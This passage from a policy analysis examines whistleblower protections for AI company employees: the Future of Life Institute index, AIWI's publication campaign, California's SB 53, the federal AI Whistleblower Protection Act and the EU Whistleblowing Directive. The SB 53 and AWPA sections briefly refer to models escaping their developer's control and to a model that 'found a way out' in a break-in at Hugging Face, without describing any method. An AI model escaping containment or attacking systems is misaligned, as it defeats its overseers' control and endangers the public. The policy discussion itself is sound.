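A bigger problem is that the Future of Life Institute judged some companies by their published rules and others largely by what they said about themselves. Its 2025 survey asked whether companies protect staff who go to regulators, journalists or civil-society groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all chose "full". For the 2026 index, the Institute could read OpenAI's and Anthropic's published policies, and it gave OpenAI 5 out of 10 and Anthropic 0 for protecting responsible disclosures to the media. Google DeepMind, whose policy outsiders cannot check,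 got 10. This is a good argument for the campaign, but it also shows that a company can lose points by publishing its policy.

The index does not independently confirm AIWI's judgments either. The Institute acknowledges that AIWI's support made its research on policy quality possible, and AIWI had contributed to the summer 2025 edition under its old name. AIWI used data from the index when it assessed OpenAI's first policy. Stuart Russell, who backs the campaign, sits on the index's panel of seven reviewers. The reviewers set the companies' grades themselves, and anyone can check whether a company has published its policy, but a poor assessment of a policy by both AIWI and the index should not count as two separate findings.

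### Whether employees dare to speak up

A good policy does little to help employees who are afraid to use it. In AIWI's interviews with current and former insiders, a large share did not know about or understand their company's internal channels. One former insider said that managers were automatically told who had taken part in training on the channels. In AIWI's anonymous survey, one respondent felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures, and another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using them. AIWI gives no sample size for the interviews or the survey, so it is unclear how common such fears are.

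For the index, the Institute instead compiled each company's public record of disputes, leaks and resignations. Meta has the widest gap between its rules and its conduct. It told the Institute it has a comprehensive internal policy and is developing a procedure for reporting catastrophic risks, including anonymously. It has also enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook policy director who wrote a memoir about the company. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book or disparaging Meta, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The Institute concluded that this and other suppression of dissent undermined Meta's reasonable policy scores. Wynn-Williams was not an AI researcher, but her case could discourage Meta's AI researchers from speaking out.

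The other records are harder to interpret. An AI engineer at Google says the company unfairly dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel, which Google disputes. A judge rejected a Google sales employee's whistleblowing claim. Neither case concerned a dangerous model. The Institute found no recent reports of retaliation at Anthropic, which gave up non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in 2024, and none at all at Mistral. A lack of reports may mean that a company treats critics well, or that nobody has dared to criticise it. Such findings can also go out of date quickly, and the index covers nothing after 3 June 2026.

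The Institute suggests a more direct test, an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. None of the six records contains such a survey. Publishing one would also be a step towards Level 2.

### Objections to publishing

A company can publish a good policy and ignore it. Transformer raised this doubt about OpenAI's first policy, asking how much of it was public relations. AIWI agrees that publication does not guarantee protection, but argues that it lets outsiders find the gaps and press for improvements. OpenAI's new policy supports this argument, since outsiders could not have noticed the missing deadline for safety concerns if OpenAI had kept the text private. To tell whether OpenAI meets the deadlines it did set, readers would still need the kind of evidence that Level 2 requires.

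The companies have said little about why they keep their policies private. When the Institute asked in 2025, xAI gave no explanation, and Anthropic replied that it expected to share more soon. Google DeepMind said its policy was public, but linked to Google's code of conduct and mentioned several internal policies. Meta answered in 2026 that all its staff can read the policy and that its code of conduct summarises it, but like the other three, it did not explain what harm publication would do.

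The Information reports that AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that these laws could expose trade secrets. That argument concerns what insiders might reveal, and AIWI reasonably replies that the policies contain no trade secrets. OpenAI has shown that a company can publish its policy and still protect its secrets. It forbids current and former employees to reveal them, except in protected disclosures (OpenAI 2026).

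AIWI goes too far, though, when it claims that companies lose nothing by publishing. Someone has to review an internal document before its release, and critics may seize on a clumsy sentence. A company may understandably hesitate if it expects little credit for a good policy and a lot of criticism for a flawed one, even if the public would benefit from seeing either.

Koch told Transformer that one company had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter, even though AIWI had offered to help the company before and after the launch. AIWI had also been asking the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels. Koch would not name the company because he was still trying to work with it, and he said he was comfortable with AIWI's legal position. Without seeing the letter, outsiders can't tell whether the company objected to the call for openness or to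 AIWI's contact with its staff.

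## What Koch and AIWI want from US and EU law

A company can rewrite its whistleblowing policy at any time, so Koch and AIWI also want protections that companies cannot withdraw. California already gives some AI employees such protection under SB 53, its 2025 AI transparency law, but Koch and AIWI want Congress to go further.

### What California protects

SB 53 applies to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Its whistleblower clause covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety tester is covered, but an engineer on another team who finds the same problem may not be. According to the text that Counsel Stack publishes, a company may not use a contract to stop covered employees from reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague who can investigate,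 or punish them for doing so.

The report must show that the company has broken SB 53's rules or that its activities pose a danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

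The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with officers and directors every quarter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that companies must clearly tell covered employees about their rights.

Ganz and Koch would prefer a lower threshold, but they mainly criticise the list of pathways, which they would replace with protection for warnings about any serious danger. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* illustrates the problem with a hypothetical model that gives terrorists extremely effective help with conventional explosives. An employee who reported this would probably have no protection, however many people the model endangered. LawAI was criticising an early draft of SB 53 with a threshold of 100 people, but the enacted law also leaves out conventional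 explosives.

An older California statute partly fills the gap by protecting employees throughout the state who report a violation of any law, internally or to the government. An engineer outside the safety team is therefore protected when reporting that the company has broken SB 53, but not when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

### The federal bill and the Hugging Face break-in

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA), which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide who report a violation of federal law or a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of casualties and doesn't specify how the danger must arise. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, note that the bill also covers security flaws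 that could let a foreign country steal a company's models.

Federal employees have had similar protection for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues say courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe before speaking up. They say New York is the only state that protects more than reports of illegality. But LawAI points out that Illinois also protects any employee who reports a substantial and specific danger in good faith.

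Koch and his co-authors illustrate the difference with an OpenAI employee who foresees the Hugging Face break-in and warns a federal agency. SB 53 lists cyberattacks by unsupervised models, so a member of the safety team could have met that condition. The employee would also have needed reasonable cause to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and a break-in at Hugging Face would not obviously cause either.

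AWPA would have given this employee a better chance of protection, but no guarantee. Bullock and Arnold expect that it would not cover highly speculative fears about the future, so a general worry that models might escape one day would probably not qualify. Test logs showing that this model had found a way out would be much stronger evidence. A court would still have to accept that an attack on one company's servers endangered public safety or national security.

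The bill also protects a warning about a danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to that danger. OpenAI could have answered that it was running its cybersecurity test in an isolated environment, and the employee would have had to explain why that was not enough.

### What AIWI would change

In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) recommend that Congress delete this condition. Koch co-wrote the analysis, which AIWI produced with the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, a think tank. The four authors object that no comparable federal law contains such a test, that the bill does not define an appropriate response, and that an employer could use even a cosmetic response as a defence. The condition also fits badly with internal reporting, since the first person to tell a manager about a danger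 may do so before the company has had any chance to respond. Deleting it is probably the most valuable amendment they propose, because it concerns the reports that existing law neglects.

Koch and AIWI also want the law to protect reports that a company has broken a state AI law. As drafted, AWPA would not protect a researcher who reports a breach of SB 53, even though most of the rules a researcher might see broken are state laws.

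Another amendment would cover outside evaluators. A researcher at an independent testing organisation may discover that an AI company reports only its favourable results, but the researcher is not the company's employee and may have no contract with it. Gitau and colleagues would protect anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement. They point out that Congress has had to widen whistleblower laws before. Senators Grassley and Patrick Leahy complained in 2010 that the Labor Department had dismissed over 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary. The wider definition would still exclude some people whom Sayidali and colleagues want to help, such as academics who test a public model without an agreement and risk losing their accounts.

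AWPA would stop a company from enforcing a non-disclosure agreement against someone who has made a protected disclosure, but this does little for an employee who reads the agreement and stays silent. Gitau and colleagues would therefore ban agreements that could reasonably be understood to forbid protected reports, whether or not the company enforces them. Their model is the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which prohibits impeding people from contacting the agency. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, including one that ended in an $18 million penalty. The rule works partly because the SEC enforces it without waiting for a victim to sue, so an AI version would need an equally active enforcer.

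The remaining proposals concern what happens after retaliation:

- If an employer acts against someone within 90 days of a report, a court would presume retaliation unless the employer proved otherwise.
- Withdrawing a visa petition in response to a report would count as retaliation, and the employee could stay and work in the country for up to two years, or longer while the case continued.
- A court could order the employer to keep the employee in their job during the case.
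- The Secretary of Labor could fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation, and an individual up to $10,000.
- Managers who knowingly retaliated could go to prison.

The 90-day rule copies a California law. It could help employees in disputes like that of Ryan Beiermeister, who was dismissed within weeks of raising objections, if the objections counted as protected reports. An employee who expects to be fired could also file a report to gain the presumption, but the employer could rebut it with evidence that it had decided on the dismissal before the report.

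The visa proposal is less well supported, because the POWER Act, which Gitau and colleagues call a direct precedent, is itself only a proposal. Protecting people when they file a complaint is still sensible, because an employee who has to leave the country can't easily wait for a verdict.

The proposed penalties are the most ambitious part. A company with $5 billion in revenue could be fined up to $50 million per violation. The maximum prison term would be one year, or five if the victim had reported a substantial and specific danger. AWPA exists largely to protect such reports, so the five-year maximum would apply in the cases it is mainly meant for. Sayidali and colleagues tell lawmakers that the remaining changes are modest. That is a fair description of the three they discuss (silencing agreements, outside testers and equity), but not of this longer list.

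### How much difference equity makes

Under AWPA, an employee who wins a retaliation case would get their job back, compensation and double the pay they lost. The bill does not specify whether lost pay includes equity. Gitau and colleagues think it probably does, but they call the case law thin and contested and want Congress to name equity in the law.

The median Anthropic engineer's pay, $557,000 a year with 44–57% of it in equity, shows what is at stake. For someone who loses a year's pay, the award would be:

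| | Equity is 44% of pay | Equity is 57% of pay |
|---|---:|---:|
| Annual pay without equity | $312,000 | $240,000 |
| Double back pay without equity | $624,000 | $479,000 |
| Double back pay with equity | $1,114,000 | $1,114,000 |

Including equity would therefore add roughly $490,000 to $635,000 for each year, but double back pay without it would still come to 86–112% of the engineer's full annual pay. Gitau and colleagues suggest that a remedy without equity covers only 20–30% of the actual economic harm. These figures do not show a shortfall that large, but it could arise if the employee also lost shares from earlier years, which may be worth several times their salary.

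Double back pay doesn't fit that second loss well, because it replaces income the employee would have earned after the retaliation. Someone in Daniel Kokotajlo's position needs protection for equity they already own. Sayidali and colleagues address this more directly by proposing to add a sentence that explicitly defines taking back equity as retaliation. Congress could adopt both changes, since double back pay would still protect future income.

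Neither award would matter much to a company that spends billions of dollars a year on stock compensation. The proposed fines would deter employers more than explicit protection for equity, which would mainly reassure employees.

### Where the US bills stand

AWPA was still a bill in August 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues considered the amendment the proposal's best chance of a vote.

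The third proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It shares many of AWPA's provisions, including double back pay and a ban on waiving the rights by contract. It defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law, but it also protects disclosures described in the statute for federal employees, which includes the "substantial and specific danger" standard. A court might read this reference as extending the standard to private AI companies, or decide it adds nothing for people outside the government. Congress could easily settle the question by writing the standard into the text.

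The draft would also suspend for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. The Future of Privacy Forum expects this to most affect laws such as SB 53, which requires an anonymous internal reporting channel and notice of employees' rights, neither of which the draft requires. Insiders in California could therefore lose some state protections while gaining national ones.

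ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported in June that many observers thought the draft unlikely to leave committee. Obernolte and Trahan then introduced part of it as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists audits, incident reports and emergency powers, but no whistleblower protections. It also names SB 53 among the state laws whose transparency and reporting rules the bill is meant to displace.

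The Hugging Face break-in did influence this bill's supporters. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add rules on containing models and hoped for a committee vote in September. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor as of 17 September. Bullock and Arnold had judged AWPA as likely to pass as any AI measure they had seen, partly because industry had not seriously opposed it, but more than a year later it had not passed.

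### Europe's law and its gaps

The European Union's general whistleblower law, the Whistleblowing Directive of 2019, protects employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through their work. Member states apply it through their own legislation. The organisation or authority that receives a report must acknowledge it within seven days and normally give feedback within three months. If the whistleblower then suffers a disadvantage at work, the employer must prove that the report was not the reason. AIWI's 90-day presumption would bring American law closer to this rule.

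The Directive covers only breaches of certain EU laws. The EU's AI Act was added to that list, but only from 2 August 2026, a year after its duties for general-purpose models began. During that year, someone who reported a breach of those duties had clear protection only if the same conduct also broke a law already on the list, such as one on product safety or data protection.

The EU AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened its own reporting channel in November 2025, during this gap. AIWI describes it as the world's first whistleblowing channel specialised in AI. Insiders can report and answer follow-up questions through it anonymously. Koch advised the Office while it was drafting its policy and communications, and Abra Ganz also advised on the channel, but it is unclear how much of the design came from them. Koch also wrote a guide to whistleblowing under the AI Act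 with Santeri Koivula of the Future of Life Institute. The guide was particularly useful before August 2026 because insiders could easily have mistaken an open channel for full legal protection.

The Directive protects only reports about breaches, so it still doesn't cover reports about dangers that break no rule. The AI Act narrows this gap by requiring developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger may itself be a breach. But the Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, which is when Koch thinks insiders are most needed. Many insiders also work in California. They can report to the AI Office, but they may not be able to use a European country's employment law against an American employer.

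The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. Until those duties apply, ignoring them is not a breach that an insider can report. The delay matters less at frontier AI companies, whose main obligations concern general-purpose models.

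### Trade secrets and going public

LawAI takes seriously the companies' objection that whistleblower laws could expose their trade secrets. If the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could get a competitor's secrets by hiring away one of its employees. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help someone reproduce it.

AWPA largely avoids these problems by protecting only reports made to a manager, a colleague with the power to act, a regulator, law enforcement, the attorney general or Congress. Bullock and Arnold note that it does not protect disclosures to the media or watchdog groups. A competitor would gain nothing from a confidential report to a regulator, so the objection is weak against the bill as it stands.

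The bill may even protect insiders too little against trade secret lawsuits. Since 2016 the Defend Trade Secrets Act has let people reveal a trade secret in confidence to the government or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An insider who reports a danger that breaks no law might therefore be protected from dismissal but still be sued for revealing a trade secret. Ganz and Koch recommend immunity from civil and criminal liability for protected disclosures, but the proposed AWPA amendments do not include it.

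The objection becomes stronger if the law also protects people who go public, and Koch has co-written conflicting advice on whether it should. In their July 2026 best-practice guide, he and Ganz recommend against seeking such protection in the United States. In the analysis of AWPA published the same month, they and their co-authors ask Congress to provide it. The two documents may reflect different judgments about what lawmakers would accept, but a congressional office that read both could not tell which one AIWI wanted it to follow.

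Under the AWPA proposal, an insider could go public if an earlier report had not led to adequate action, if the danger was serious and imminent, or if they reasonably believed that using official channels would be futile or lead to retaliation. The EU Directive already protects public disclosure under similar conditions, and allows people who meet them to reveal trade secrets.

The last condition could make the exception the rule, because an insider who reasonably shared Koch's worries about retaliation and regulators' lack of expertise could go straight to a journalist. Gitau and colleagues exclude classified information from this protection, but not trade secrets. Congress could address much of this objection by also excluding model weights and instructions for reproducing a dangerous capability. The public does not need these details to learn that a company has ignored a warning.
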